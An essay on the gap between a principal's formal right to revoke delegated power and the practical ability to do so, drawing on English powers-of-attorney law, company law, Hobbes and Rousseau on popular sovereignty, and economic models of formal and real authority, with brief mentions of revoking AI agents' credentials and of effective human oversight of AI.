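# Formal revocability and the practical capacity to take back delegated power

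## The right to take power back and the ability to do it

A power of attorney is a legal document in which one person, the donor, authorises another, the attorney, to make decisions on the donor's behalf. An attorney may run a bank account, sell a house or agree to medical treatment. The donor normally keeps the right to cancel the arrangement, which is part of what makes it safe to sign, but may be unable to use that right when it matters. The same problem can arise wherever someone delegates power but means to keep the final say, as shareholders do with directors, a parliament does with a government, or an official does with software whose recommendations the official must approve.

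The principal is the person or body that hands over power and keeps a right to take it back. The delegate is the person, body or machine that receives the power. Formal revocability is a legal or technical right to cancel a delegation or overrule its use, such as a contract clause, a vote of dismissal or an off switch. Practical capacity to revoke is the ability to use that right effectively and in time, with consequences the principal would accept. A principal can have formal revocability without practical capacity, as the law on powers of attorney in England and Wales shows.

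At common law, a power of attorney ended when the donor lost the mental capacity to make the decisions in question. This prevented attorneys from acting after the donor could no longer supervise them, but it also left the donor without an attorney just when they needed one. Many people saw the rule as a defect, and Parliament changed it in 1985 after the Law Commission proposed doing so, as Lewison (2009) recounts in *J, Re (Enduring Power of Attorney)*, a judgment of the Court of Protection. Automatic termination remains a problem in the wider law of agency, and *A principal's mental incapacity and "termination" of the agent's authority* (Leow, 2024) proposes delaying it to avoid unfair results.

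Donors have used lasting powers of attorney under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* since October 2007. Section 9 requires the attorney's authority to include decisions made when the donor "no longer has capacity". Section 13 lets the donor revoke the power "at any time when he has capacity to do so". Donors can therefore revoke the power only while they are still able to supervise the attorney.

Revocation is simple for a competent donor. According to the government's guide, *Make, register or end a lasting power of attorney*, the donor signs a short deed of revocation before a witness and sends it, with the original document, to the Office of the Public Guardian, the agency that keeps the register. According to the same guide, an attorney for property and money can start work as soon as the agency has registered the power, if the donor permits it. For some years, the donor may therefore be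 able to read the bank statements, ask questions and cancel the power. If the donor later loses mental capacity, the attorney keeps the power but the donor can no longer revoke it.

In *SAD v SED* (2017), the Court of Protection considered what a donor must understand to revoke a power of attorney. According to Kings Chambers, whose barrister Francesca Gardner appeared in the case, the judge thought the relevant information was who the attorneys are, what authority they have, why revocation is necessary or expedient, what would foreseeably follow from it, and why the donor appointed the attorneys. The donor, SED, had bipolar disorder and had appointed family members to protect her property during hypomanic phases. She then tried to revoke the power during what her family said was such a phase. The judge found that she lacked the capacity to do so. The court had no evidence that the family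 might act against her interests, but it ended the power because of the strength of her wishes and put an independent deputy in charge of her money.

Principals sometimes deliberately give up the practical ability to take power back. SED originally wanted an arrangement that would hold against her own later decisions, and a power she could cancel in any state of mind would have been useless for that. Her plan complicates any simple complaint about rights that fail when their holders try to use them.

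Donors who signed the older enduring power of attorney before October 2007 are in a weaker position still. An attorney who has reason to believe that the donor is becoming mentally incapable must apply to register the power. Once it is registered, as Lewison notes, only a court order can revoke it, and the donor can no longer give the attorney instructions. The attorney's application therefore starts the process that ends the donor's right to revoke the power without a court.

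Under section 22 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the Court of Protection may revoke a lasting power of attorney for a donor who lacks the capacity to do so, if the attorney has exceeded the authority given, has acted against the donor's best interests or proposes to do either. It may also revoke the power if someone obtained it by fraud or undue pressure. The court holds the right in the donor's place, but it has to find out that something is wrong before it can act.

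The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows how long that takes. The register held 10.6 million lasting and enduring powers of attorney. The agency received 13,183 concerns during the year and accepted 3,645 of them for investigation. Investigations took an average of 198 working days, more than nine months, against a target of 70 and an average of 138 the year before. Thirteen per cent of investigations led to court action. Another 82% needed no further action because the investigation had resolved the matter or found no evidence of wrongdoing. The agency looks at urgent dangers sooner, completing 97% of its safeguarding risk assessments within two days.

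One case in the report began when a local authority suspected attorneys of neglecting a donor and giving away the donor's money. The attorneys would not produce accounts, so investigators went to the banks and found that the donor was in debt. The donor had also suffered significant injuries. The court revoked both powers and appointed a deputy, but it did so because an outsider had noticed the problem, and only after the donor had been harmed.

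The importance of a working right of revocation depends on what the delegation becomes without it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act inside a person's online accounts, argues that without effective revocation such an arrangement "would begin to resemble account transfer". It therefore argues that a cancel button is not enough, and that revocation should also invalidate the agent's live credentials and stop any queued automated actions.

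### Overruling, withdrawing and undoing

"Taking power back" can mean that the principal overrules one decision but leaves the delegate in place, withdraws the authority so that the delegate makes no further decisions, or undoes what the delegate has already done. A right to do one of these does not guarantee the others.

A donor can sometimes overrule an attorney without being able to revoke the attorney's power. Under section 11 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney for health and welfare cannot make a decision that the donor is able to make. Courts assess capacity separately for each decision, and the law firm Kingsley Napley points out that someone may be able to revoke a power but unable to make a new one. A woman with dementia may understand whether she wants a tooth out, in which case her answer prevails over her attorney's. But if she cannot understand what authority the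 attorney holds or what would follow from ending it, she cannot revoke the power. Even when she is able to make a decision, the attorney may make it for her on a reasonable belief that she lacks capacity.

Company law provides the opposite case. The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, a standard constitution for British companies, put directors in charge of the business and leave shareholders a "reserve power", which they keep but do not ordinarily use. Shareholders may direct the board to do or not do something by special resolution, which takes 75% of the votes, according to Queen Mary University of London's guidance on the articles. Under section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006*, they can dismiss a director with only an ordinary resolution, which the law firm RWK Goodman (2018) puts at anything above 50%. Shareholders with 60% of the votes can therefore remove every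 director, but they cannot order the board to drop a contract.

Shareholders can also influence the contract indirectly, by replacing the directors with people who share their view, but this takes longer. It requires at least 28 days' notice, gives the old directors a right to speak at the meeting, and may lead to compensation for them. The board may have signed the contract by then, and under the articles even a special resolution does not invalidate what directors did before it passed.

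Being able to undo a delegate's decisions without being able to veto them or end the delegate's authority is rarer, but examples are easy to construct. Suppose a shopkeeper hires a buyer for a fixed year, with full discretion over stock and no right of early dismissal, and all the suppliers sell on sale or return. The shopkeeper cannot veto an order or end the buyer's authority early, but can send back whatever arrives.

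Undoing is usually the hardest of the three, and lawmakers often exclude it deliberately. In the European Union's AI Act, the Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) delegate power to the Commission, the EU's executive, to amend or supplement parts of the law. The European Commission's text of *Article 97* separates all three acts. Either institution can block a new measure by objecting within three months of notification, or six if either extends the period. Either can also revoke the delegation at any time. Revocation does not affect measures already in force, so an institution that misses the deadline to object can prevent further measures, but the existing one stays in force unless the institution can get the law or the measure changed.

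Rules that limit the effect of revocation usually exist to protect outsiders who relied on the delegate. In English law, if a third party deals with an attorney without knowing that the donor has revoked the power, the transaction is as valid as if the power were still in force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the common-law version of this principle to AI agents. Revocation ends the agent's actual authority, but a principal who has presented the agent as authorised stays bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith and without notice. Ordinary notice is too slow for an agent that may deal with many parties at machine speed. The paper proposes a system in which each counterparty's software refuses a revoked credential and a log records when the revocation reached that counterparty. This would shorten the time between revocation and the counterparty learning of it, and leave evidence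 of how long that took, but someone would still have to bear any losses incurred in the meantime.

### The conditions of practical capacity

A right to take power back is usable when seven things are true of the principal.

1. The principal learns in time that something is wrong. News that arrives after the money has gone may justify a dismissal but prevents nothing.
2. The principal can judge the matter, which takes enough information, skill and time to tell a bad decision from a good one that looks odd.
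3. The principal is independent of the delegate. A principal who owes a job, a seat or all of its information to the delegate has reason to hold back, or no grounds on which to act.
4. The principal can reach a decision under its own rules. For an individual this means mental capacity. A body has to be able to meet, make up a quorum and find the required majority.
5. Others would accept the principal's acting. A right can be good in law and still be one that nobody thinks its holder may use, as with the British monarch's right to refuse assent to a bill.
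6. The order would take effect. The delegate has to stop, or else the banks, officials, soldiers or machines that carry out the delegate's instructions have to stop following them.
7. The principal can manage without the delegate. This requires a fallback, meaning some other way for the work to get done, at a price the principal would pay.

The neglected donor in the Public Guardian's case did not meet several of these conditions. The attorneys controlled the accounts, so the donor had no independent source of information. Assessors had found the donor unable to deal with the concerns or with the operation of the power. The seventh condition was met only because the state had provided for it. The Office of the Public Guardian keeps a panel of professional deputies for cases where nobody else is willing or suitable, and in January 2026 it enlarged the panel from 52 members to 127. SED, by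 contrast, knew who her attorneys were and wanted to remove them, but a legal finding about her judgement prevented her.

Philosophers and computer scientists who study human supervision of machines have proposed a shorter list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient: the overseer has causal power over the system, epistemic access (adequate knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access covers the first two conditions above, and causal power covers most of the sixth. Fitting intentions overlap with independence, though a perfectly independent overseer may not care about the task. Such intentions are also hard to secure by design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting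 interests from overseeing badly, and suggests that motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

The shorter list describes one person at one post. It does not include, as separate items, failure to form a majority, a custom against acting, or work that stops when the delegate leaves. These problems are common when the principal is an electorate, a legislature or a board.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also points out that different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power. The same holds for the seven conditions, and much depends on what the principal wants to do. To overrule one decision, a principal needs to understand that decision but can usually do without a fallback, because the delegate stays on. Withdrawing the delegation takes less knowledge of any single decision, since general distrust may be reason enough, but the principal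 must then place all of the delegate's work elsewhere. To undo what the delegate has done, the principal often needs the consent of third parties who dealt with the delegate in good faith and have no reason to give up what they got.

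## Hobbes on a people that can no longer meet

When a donor loses mental capacity, a court can revoke the power of attorney on the donor's behalf, but a sovereign people has no court above it to do this. In *De Cive* (1642), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considered whether a sovereign people that gives supreme power to one man for a limited time can take it back. His answer depends on when the people will next meet and who decides whether they may.

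Hobbes distinguishes a people from a crowd, which has as many wills as members and so cannot own, promise or command anything. A crowd becomes a people, a single artificial person, when its members agree to accept what the majority decides. According to article 5 of chapter VII, it remains a people only while everybody knows the day and place of the next meeting and anyone who wishes can attend. Without that knowledge the members will meet "at divers times, and places, that is in factions, or not at all". They are then a "dissolute multitude", a crowd with nothing to bind it, and can neither act nor hold a right. In Hobbes's reading of the Greek word for democracy, the standing schedule of meetings makes the *demos*, the people, and majority voting gives it *kratos*, power.

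Article 6 adds that the people must either meet often enough that no danger can arise between meetings, or let one man or a council exercise their power in the interval. A people that cannot sit all year therefore has to delegate, and its delegate has an advantage over it from the start. Hobbes observes in article 13 that a single ruler is "alwayes in a present capacity to execute his authority", whereas an assembly can act only when it sits.

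### Four temporary monarchs and a sleeping king

In article 16 Hobbes imagines a people that elects a monarch for life but doesn't give him the right to pass on the crown. He describes four arrangements for the people's later meetings and compares each with a king who goes to sleep and leaves a deputy in charge.

If the people goes home without fixing a meeting for after the monarch's death, it ceases to exist at once, and the monarch holds absolute power, including the power to choose his successor. Hobbes thinks that gratitude obliges the monarch to prevent the state from collapsing when he dies, either by naming an heir or by appointing a day and place where willing subjects can assemble, but the choice is his. If he did neither, every subject would be free to gather followers and seize power. Hobbes compares such a people to a king without an heir who entrusts his authority to someone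 until he wakes from a sleep. Because he will never wake, he has given his authority away for good.

If the people fixes a time and place to meet after the monarch's death, it keeps supreme power throughout his reign. The monarch has only the use of that power, as a tenant may take the harvest from land he does not own. When he dies, the people resumes its power under its old right, without a new agreement. Hobbes gives some evidence for this in an earlier work, *The Elements of Law*, in the chapter *Of the Three Sorts of Commonwealth*: elected kings who wanted their children to succeed them had to obtain the people's consent. He compares the people in this case to a king who sleeps for a season and takes back the administration when he wakes. The arrangement is a case of automatic expiry, in which delegated power returns to the principal at the end of a term unless the principal grants it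 again. It gives the people no way to remove a bad monarch while he lives.

The people can dismiss him before his term ends if it has also fixed meetings during that term. Hobbes then calls the man the "Prime Officer of the People" and denies that he is a monarch. He reasons that a body with the most immediate power to act cannot hold command on terms that stop it from using that command. If the people may assemble next month, it can also dismiss its officer next month, whatever term it gave him. The people is then like a king who is awake and can recall his deputy's commission whenever he pleases.

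Hobbes takes his example from the Roman dictatorship, an office that gave one man exceptional powers for a limited time. During the war against Hannibal, the dictator Fabius Maximus avoided battle, while his second-in-command, Minucius, wanted to fight. The Roman people voted to give Minucius powers equal to those of Fabius, and Hobbes treats this as proof that they could remove a dictator before his term ended.

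The ancient evidence supports a weaker claim. According to Plutarch's *Life of Fabius Maximus*, the people did not dare to force Fabius to resign, and gave Minucius an equal share in the command instead. They acted at the urging of Metilius, a tribune, who held the only office that kept its powers under a dictator. Fabius's appointment was also unusual. Plutarch's translator, Bernadotte Perrin, notes that only a consul could name a dictator, and that the people had chosen Fabius themselves because no consul was there. The people also did not use their power well. An ancient summary of Livy's history, published by Livius, relates that Minucius took his part of the divided army into battle on unfavourable ground. An inscription reproduced in Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* credits Fabius with coming to his rescue.

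Hobbes's last arrangement allows the people to meet only when the monarch summons it. He thinks the people then dissolves immediately and the monarch's power becomes absolute, even though everyone meant it to be temporary. He compares the people to a king who cannot wake until his deputy consents, and who "loses at once both his power, and his life".

The French jurist Jean Bodin had made a similar argument about the English Parliament in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576). Parliament could neither assemble nor adjourn without a royal command, and Bodin took this as sufficient proof that it had no independent power to decide anything. Some present-day legislatures depend on a ruler in much the same way.

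### Why the right disappears

Hobbes's argument about the monarch who controls the summons has five steps.

1. Only a person can hold a right or receive a promise, whether that person is a human being or a body with a single will.
2. A crowd acquires a single will only by meeting and accepting the majority's decision.
3. It remains one body between meetings only if it has already fixed the next one.
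4. This people has fixed no meeting, and only the monarch can call one.
5. Once the people goes home, therefore, no body exists to hold the right to recall him, and a right without a holder is no right.

Hobbes thinks a monarch's oath to call the people together every year makes no difference, because the people now exist as a body only at his discretion. In article 17, Hobbes adds that any promise is void if keeping it would damage the ruler's power, because a ruler who keeps supreme power cannot have meant to give up something necessary to it. On that view, an oath to convene an assembly that could depose the monarch would be void even if somebody were left to enforce it.

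For Hobbes, a people that can no longer meet loses the right to take back its power as well as the ability, which is more drastic than a gap between formal revocability and practical capacity. Anyone who later gathers the population is founding a new state, because there is no old power left to recover.

The third step is the most open to doubt. Hobbes says that a people waiting for its monarch to die keeps its right, though it too cannot act in the meantime. He compares it to a sleeper, who stops giving commands but keeps the power to command, provided he can wake without his deputy's permission. This is a good reason to care who controls the summons, but it does not show that a people without a summons has lost its right rather than just the ability to use it. A prisoner who cannot reach a court, for example, still owns his house. Hobbes could reply that the prisoner still exists while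 locked up, whereas an assembly exists only through its meetings. That reply works only if nothing else, such as shared laws or a register of citizens, can keep them a people while they cannot meet.

Bodin agreed that a sovereign could keep power while somebody else used it. He wrote that however much a sovereign delegates, there remains "a reserve of right in his own person" to intervene or revoke. He therefore classed the Roman dictator as an agent. Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist who wrote between Bodin and Hobbes, objected that "those Powers, which have the same Effects, should be called the same Name" (quoted by the legal scholar Aziz Huq in *The People Reconsidered*, 2016). Grotius argued that a dictator was sovereign during his term, because he did everything that an absolute king does and nobody could annul it. He cited the dictator Papirius Cursor, who condemned his second-in-command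 to death for fighting without orders, when the people could only plead for the man's life.

Grotius did not extend this to rulers whom the people could dismiss at any time, because those who could dismiss them could also cancel what they did. He and Hobbes therefore disagree mainly about a ruler whom nobody can remove until a fixed date. For a subject of such a ruler, Grotius's description is more informative, since the people's right does not affect what the ruler does before that date. Hobbes's description explains why nobody needs the ruler's permission to take back power when the term ends.

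### Meeting without a summons

People can gather without an appointment, and Hobbes's own account of how states begin relies on this. The founders had no state to call them together, yet their willingness to meet was enough to bind them to the majority. It is unclear why their descendants could not do the same. The obstacle for Hobbes is obligation, since the subjects have promised one another to obey the monarch and so may not "frame the City anew" without his consent. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau answers in *The Social Contract* (1762) that if all the citizens assembled and agreed to break their compact, nobody could doubt that they had broken it legitimately. But this requires unanimity, and a crowd that gathers on its own initiative hardly ever includes everyone.

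An unplanned gathering also has trouble showing that it is the people. The philosopher Justin Steinberg recalls in *On Sandra Leonie Field* that many of those who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 thought they were the people taking back their government. They were a minority trying to overturn the majority's vote. A meeting open to everyone, on a date fixed in advance, settles who may speak for the people before anyone quarrels about it.

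Rousseau accepts this and holds that a meeting outside the prescribed forms is void. He also sees how this requirement helps rulers. In the chapter *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, he describes a prince who forbids assemblies on the pretext of keeping the peace, then treats the resulting silence as support. His example is the decemvirs, Roman magistrates elected for a year and kept on for a second, who tried to hold on to power by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet. His remedy is periodic assemblies convened by law, which do not depend on a summons from the ruler. Each assembly would hold two votes, one on whether to keep the form of government and one on whether to leave the present officials in charge. The government's authority would lapse while the people were assembled.

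Modern electorates do not assemble in this sense. They vote at thousands of polling stations, mostly without having debated with one another. Richard Tuck, in *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2015), argues that Rousseau's theory allowed for this. Rousseau separated sovereignty, which decides the fundamental laws, from government, which runs the country, and he treated voting as the citizen's main act. Citizens too busy or too numerous for a permanent assembly could then decide fundamental questions by plebiscite and leave the rest to others. Tuck traces the distinction back to Bodin and also finds it in Hobbes's sleeping king. In an early instance of such a plebiscite, Massachusetts put a draft constitution to a statewide vote in 1778, and Huq reports that voters rejected it by 9,972 to 2,063.

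Polling day can therefore serve as Hobbes's known day and place, so long as voters can count on its coming. They usually can when choosing representatives, but in many countries the government or legislature decides whether to hold a referendum. A review of Tuck's book in the London Review of Books, written shortly before Britain's 2016 vote on membership of the European Union, denied that the vote would be a moment when the sovereign people woke. The government had chosen to call it, and when, to manage divisions in its own party. The voters then rejected the government's recommendation to remain, which shows that an electorate can surprise the delegate that summons it, but they could not have called the referendum themselves.

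Huq finds a stronger case in the United States. Under Article V of the Constitution, either Congress or a convention requested by two-thirds of the state legislatures proposes an amendment, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it. The people who authorised the Constitution cannot change it without Congress or the states, and Huq describes them in Hobbes's phrase as "radically dissolved". Tuck considers the legal scholar Akhil Amar's theory that the people keep an implicit power of amendment, but sets it aside as inconsistent with early American thinking.

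Hobbes's phrase is too strong for this case. Americans elect Congress and the state legislatures on dates that members cannot simply ignore, and they can replace members who block an amendment. But they have no lawful way to amend the Constitution if successive representatives all refuse.

Huq doubts that direct popular action would be much better. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no simple voting procedure can reliably establish what a group wants, and Huq thinks California's experience with direct democracy has been unhappy. He has more sympathy for Grotius and for the Abbé Sieyès, a French pamphleteer of 1789 who held that citizens form a common will by proposing, listening and changing their minds, which they cannot do by voting from separate homes. Hobbes can answer part of this criticism, since he needs only an agreement to treat the majority's decision as everyone's. But if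 the result depends on how somebody frames the question, a people with a guaranteed polling day also needs some control over what is on the ballot.

### Authority and effective power

Even a people that meets on its appointed day may find that nobody carries out its decision. Sandra Field's *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (2014) distinguishes two Latin terms that English translates as "power": *potestas*, the right to command, and *potentia*, the ability to bring something about. Field argues that Hobbes conflated the two in *De Cive*. He held that subjects transfer their strength to the sovereign by promising to obey, and he assumed that fear of punishment would make most of them keep the promise.

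By the time of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes had separated authority from effective power. He now defined a person's power as the "present means to obtain some future apparent good", and those means consist largely of other people's support. A sovereign can punish only if soldiers, guards and judges do their part, and each does so because he expects the others to. A sovereign can therefore keep full authority while losing effective power. Field's example is Charles I, who met resistance when he tried to impose a prayer book on Scotland and to collect a tax called Ship Money. His concessions showed how weak he was and encouraged further demands.

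Field, in *On Sandra Leonie Field*, applies the distinction to the sleeping people. Its subjects obey the government every day and the people only rarely. If the people votes against the government, officials and citizens may go on obeying the government out of habit or interest, and the country may drift towards civil war. A people that foresees this may avoid asking itself controversial questions. Steinberg objects that an unused power can still be real. A driver on cruise control has power over the car without touching the pedals, because the driver could brake. Field accepts this when there is good reason to expect the power to work if used. But a people has less reason to rely on officials who take daily orders from the government it wants to overrule than a driver has to rely on the brakes.

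How far this worry goes depends on the case. The Roman army did divide between Fabius and Minucius as the people had voted. Field also believes that the problem led Hobbes to abandon the sleeping sovereign in *Leviathan*, but Steinberg doubts this. Hobbes kept at least part of the legal doctrine, since in the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* he still denies that elective kings own the sovereign power they exercise.

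Rousseau's fixed assemblies matter for effective power as well as for authority. Although they give the people no soldiers, a ruler who wants to prevent a meeting has to break the law openly, in front of the people whose obedience he needs. If meetings require a summons, he can prevent them by not issuing one. Rousseau did not expect fixed assemblies to stop every usurper, and he advised that the stronger the government, the more often the people should meet.

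## Why the person with the last word often does not decide

Unlike Hobbes's people, a manager who can overrule her staff can act without being summoned and can normally expect them to obey. She may still approve almost everything they propose, because she doesn't know enough to improve on it. Economists have worked out when this is sensible and what she would lose by interfering more.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve proposals from the company's divisions without judging them independently. Their model reduces this chain to one superior, the principal, and one delegate.

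### Approving what one cannot judge

The superior (she) and the delegate (he) can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. At the start the projects look alike. One would bring the superior her highest profit, B. The delegate's favourite would give him a private benefit, b, perhaps because it would help his career or take less work. Some projects would do each of them serious harm, so picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing, which brings both of them zero.

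1. The superior chooses how hard to investigate. Her effort gives her a probability E of learning what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The effort costs her g_P(E), which rises ever more steeply as E approaches certainty.
2. The delegate makes the same kind of choice. He learns the projects' values with probability e, at a cost of g_A(e).
3. If he has learned them, he recommends his favourite. If he hasn't, he recommends doing nothing.
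4. The superior decides. If she knows the projects' values, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommended. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal.

She approves in ignorance because of what the alternatives are worth. The delegate's favourite brings her αB on average, where α is a number above 0 and no higher than 1 that measures how well his choice serves her. Rejecting it brings her nothing, and a random substitute would probably lose her money. Rubber-stamping is therefore rational for her, given what she knows. Her expected payoff is

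u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E).

The term E·B covers the case where she learns the facts and takes her best project. The middle term covers the case where she stays ignorant, with probability 1 − E, but the delegate is informed, and she receives αB from his favourite. The last term is the cost of her investigation. The delegate has real authority when he knows the projects' values and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e, even though she always keeps the right to overrule him.

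The argument assumes that the delegate's preferred project benefits the superior on average. Aghion and Tirole point out in a note that if some of the projects he might want would lose her money, she can do better than approve blindly. If he can produce evidence that she can verify, she can withhold approval until he has ruled out the losing projects. A superior can therefore use a veto to get information from a delegate who knows more than she does, but only if she can check his evidence.

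### A better delegate and a weaker reason to check

Some invented figures show how far real authority can move. Suppose that B = 1, that investigating costs the superior 1.25·E²/2, and that e is fixed. Without investigating she would receive αe on average, so a small increase in E gains her 1 − αe per unit and costs her 1.25·E per unit. She does best where these are equal, at E = (1 − αe)/1.25. The table compares a middling delegate with one who is better informed and whose aims are closer to hers. In its fourth row, α is the chance that both parties have the same favourite, as in the simplest version of the model.

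| Illustration | α = 0.5, e = 0.5 | α = 0.9, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The superior knows the facts and decides | 60% | about 12% |
| The delegate decides | 20% | about 84% |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 20% | about 4% |
| The superior rejects his proposal for her own | 15% | about 1% |
| The superior's payoff, after the cost of checking | 0.475 | 0.863 |
| The part of that payoff that checking adds | 0.225 | 0.008 |

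Her formal right is the same in both columns, but with the better delegate she uses it in about one in a hundred decisions, and being able to investigate adds less than 1% to her payoff. She has less to gain from investigating because this delegate is better and more closely aligned with her. She is also much better off, so nobody has usurped her authority, and telling her to check more would be bad advice.

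### Other ways to lose control

Overload has a similar effect. In an extension of their model, Aghion and Tirole give the superior several delegates and assume that monitoring each one becomes harder as her total attention to them increases. Each delegate then receives less scrutiny. They find that the best-run firm is always overloaded, in the sense that one more employee would reduce profit if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. Overload is still worthwhile because an overstretched superior is less able to meddle, and staff who expect to get their way put in more effort. Merely promising to supervise less would not have the same effect, because the promise would not be credible.

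Urgency also favours the delegate. Suppose the proposal is for a product that a rival will soon make obsolete. Each week that the person who must approve it spends investigating is a week without sales, so the shorter the product's life, the less time she spends. If she trusts the delegate enough, she approves without investigating at all. Company directors and outside members of a thesis jury can end up in this position. If they get involved only once the document is finished, they usually have little choice but to accept it.

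When several partners share the profit, each would like the others to do the checking, and together they usually check less than a single owner would. But if checking quickly gets harder the more of it one person does, many small checks can add up to more than one large one. Superiors with different aims may each investigate because they distrust the others' advice, or the delegate may play them off against one another. A bonus linked to profit makes the delegate work harder and gives the superior less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole cite the historian Alfred Chandler, who observed that General Electric's head office in the 1980s relied on budgets and bonuses to run its mature businesses and focused on fields such as aircraft engines and medical equipment.

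They also consider a delegate who can start work without approval and a superior who can stop him later but loses something by doing so. If she loses 5 by reversing a project, she will leave it alone when the better choice would have brought her 2, and step in when it would have brought her 20. Their examples are impeachment and company takeovers. The delegate is safe as long as the superior would lose more than she gained by reversing him, even if she knows exactly what he is doing.

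### The cost of easy overruling

The superior's checking also reduces the delegate's effort. He gains from his research only if she remains ignorant, because otherwise she picks her favourite whatever he has found. He therefore increases his effort until (1 − E)·b equals the cost of a little more. In another invented example, let b = 1 and let his effort e cost e²/2, so that e = 1 − E. If she learns the facts 60% of the time, he learns them only 40% of the time. If she cuts her figure to 20%, his rises to 80%.

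With α = 0.9, her expected profit before the cost of checking is 0.744 when she checks a lot and 0.776 when she checks little, so she would do better to check less even if checking were free. With α = 0.5, the figures are 0.68 and 0.52, and close supervision is worth the discouragement it causes.

A delegate whom the superior can overrule may also keep information from her. Suppose he knows something that would make her investigation easier. If she learns the facts, he receives βb, where b is his payoff from his own favourite option and β measures how well her favourite suits him. If she doesn't, he gets his own favourite with probability e. He therefore gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.95, a delegate with a β of 0.9 does better to say nothing, even though they agree on almost everything. In the basic model, a delegate whom she cannot overrule has no such reason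 to stay silent, because he is free to ignore what she learns and so her knowledge can only help him.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior may gain by giving a decision away altogether, especially when the decision matters little to her and a great deal to the delegate. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, think this literature has overstated how much interference discourages people. Their counterexample is Steve Jobs at Apple, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. His designers often said his interventions motivated them.

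In one model, the delegate looks for an idea, and the superior then investigates that idea instead of searching for a rival. Her checking encourages him if the ideas she would reject would, on balance, have hurt him too. Suppose she would reject two equally likely kinds of design, one that would hurt the delegate's reputation by 6 and one that would benefit him by 2. Her scrutiny prevents more harm to him than benefit, so he works harder. If the second kind would benefit him by 8, the same scrutiny would discourage him.

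The Jobs example is an anecdote, and his designers had unusual reason to share his taste. But in the model, overruling can weaken the delegate's incentives, depending on whether the superior mostly catches mistakes or mostly imposes her own preferences. Orzach and Quist also find that a superior who can adjust how hard it is for her to investigate will never make it harder when her involvement would motivate the delegate. If managers are absent when their staff want more guidance, something outside the model must be keeping them away.

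### Decision rights on loan

A boss who wants to encourage a subordinate could promise not to overrule him. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that she can make the promise binding. Inside a firm, they argue, the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and subordinates' decision rights are "loaned, not owned". She may still keep the promise, because if she broke it she would lose the subordinate's trust, and with it the effort he makes when he expects to get his way.

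Suppose first that the boss can see what each proposal is worth before she approves it. She has promised to approve them all, and the subordinate brings her one that will lose her money. Write Y_L for her payoff from that bad project, a negative number. Y_D is her average payoff per period while the informal delegation lasts, Y_C is her average payoff if she goes back to vetoing whatever she dislikes, and r is the interest rate per period. If she honours the promise, she takes the loss now and keeps the arrangement, which is worth Y_L + Y_D/r. If she vetoes the project, she avoids the loss but gets only Y_C from then on, which is worth Y_C/r. She keeps her word if

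Y_D − Y_C > −r·Y_L.

With Y_L = −10 and r = 0.1, delegation has to bring the boss more than 1 extra per period. If the bad project would lose her 100, delegation has to bring her more than 10. A higher r raises the required gain in the same way, and r can represent impatience as well as the return on money. A boss who expects to retire next year has little future trust to lose, so her staff have less reason to rely on her promises.

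A boss who learns a project's value only after approving it cannot pick out the bad ones to veto. If the projects her subordinate favours make her money on average, she will approve them without any promise from him. If they lose her money on average, she will refuse them all unless he promises to propose only projects that are good for her. He is tempted to break that promise when he finds a project that would benefit him at her expense, because she will approve it and discover the breach only when the results come in. His reason to keep the promise is that she can refuse all his proposals afterwards.

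The two papers disagree about whether formal authority can legally move within an organisation. Aghion and Tirole hold that it can, and their model of full delegation covers an employee who receives "an irrevocable right to make this particular decision" by contract. They add that company charters, custom and legislation can also confer such rights. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue that the boss can formally give a decision away only by putting it outside the firm, for example by selling the division that makes it.

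At the top of a firm, company law supports Aghion and Tirole, since under the British model articles a simple majority of shareholders cannot overrule the board. Lower down, Baker and his co-authors are closer to the truth, because a head office that lets a division choose its own suppliers can reorganise the division next year. Even the directors' protected right to decide is only as secure as their jobs, since the same majority can remove them for using it.

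Aghion and Tirole also describe an informal bargain, in which a patient superior who deals with many delegates can build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she knows she could do better and holds back on purpose. She can overrule her delegates effectively, but they make less effort if she does. A superior who rubber-stamps doesn't face that loss, because she doesn't know when to overrule.

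### Testing the models

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game for 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. In each round, a principal and an agent faced 36 cards on a screen. One lay face up and paid both of them a small sum. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and the other 33 paid nothing. The principal could give the agent the final choice of card, but could not take it back during that round. Each player then bought a chance of seeing all the cards.

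People approved and overruled almost exactly as the model predicts. Principals who had kept control and seen the cards always chose their own favourite, and those who hadn't seen them followed the agent's recommendation 94.1% of the time. The experimenters designed the game so that the agent's favourite was good for both players, so the result shows that people recognise when approving benefits them, but not how often real delegates deserve approval.

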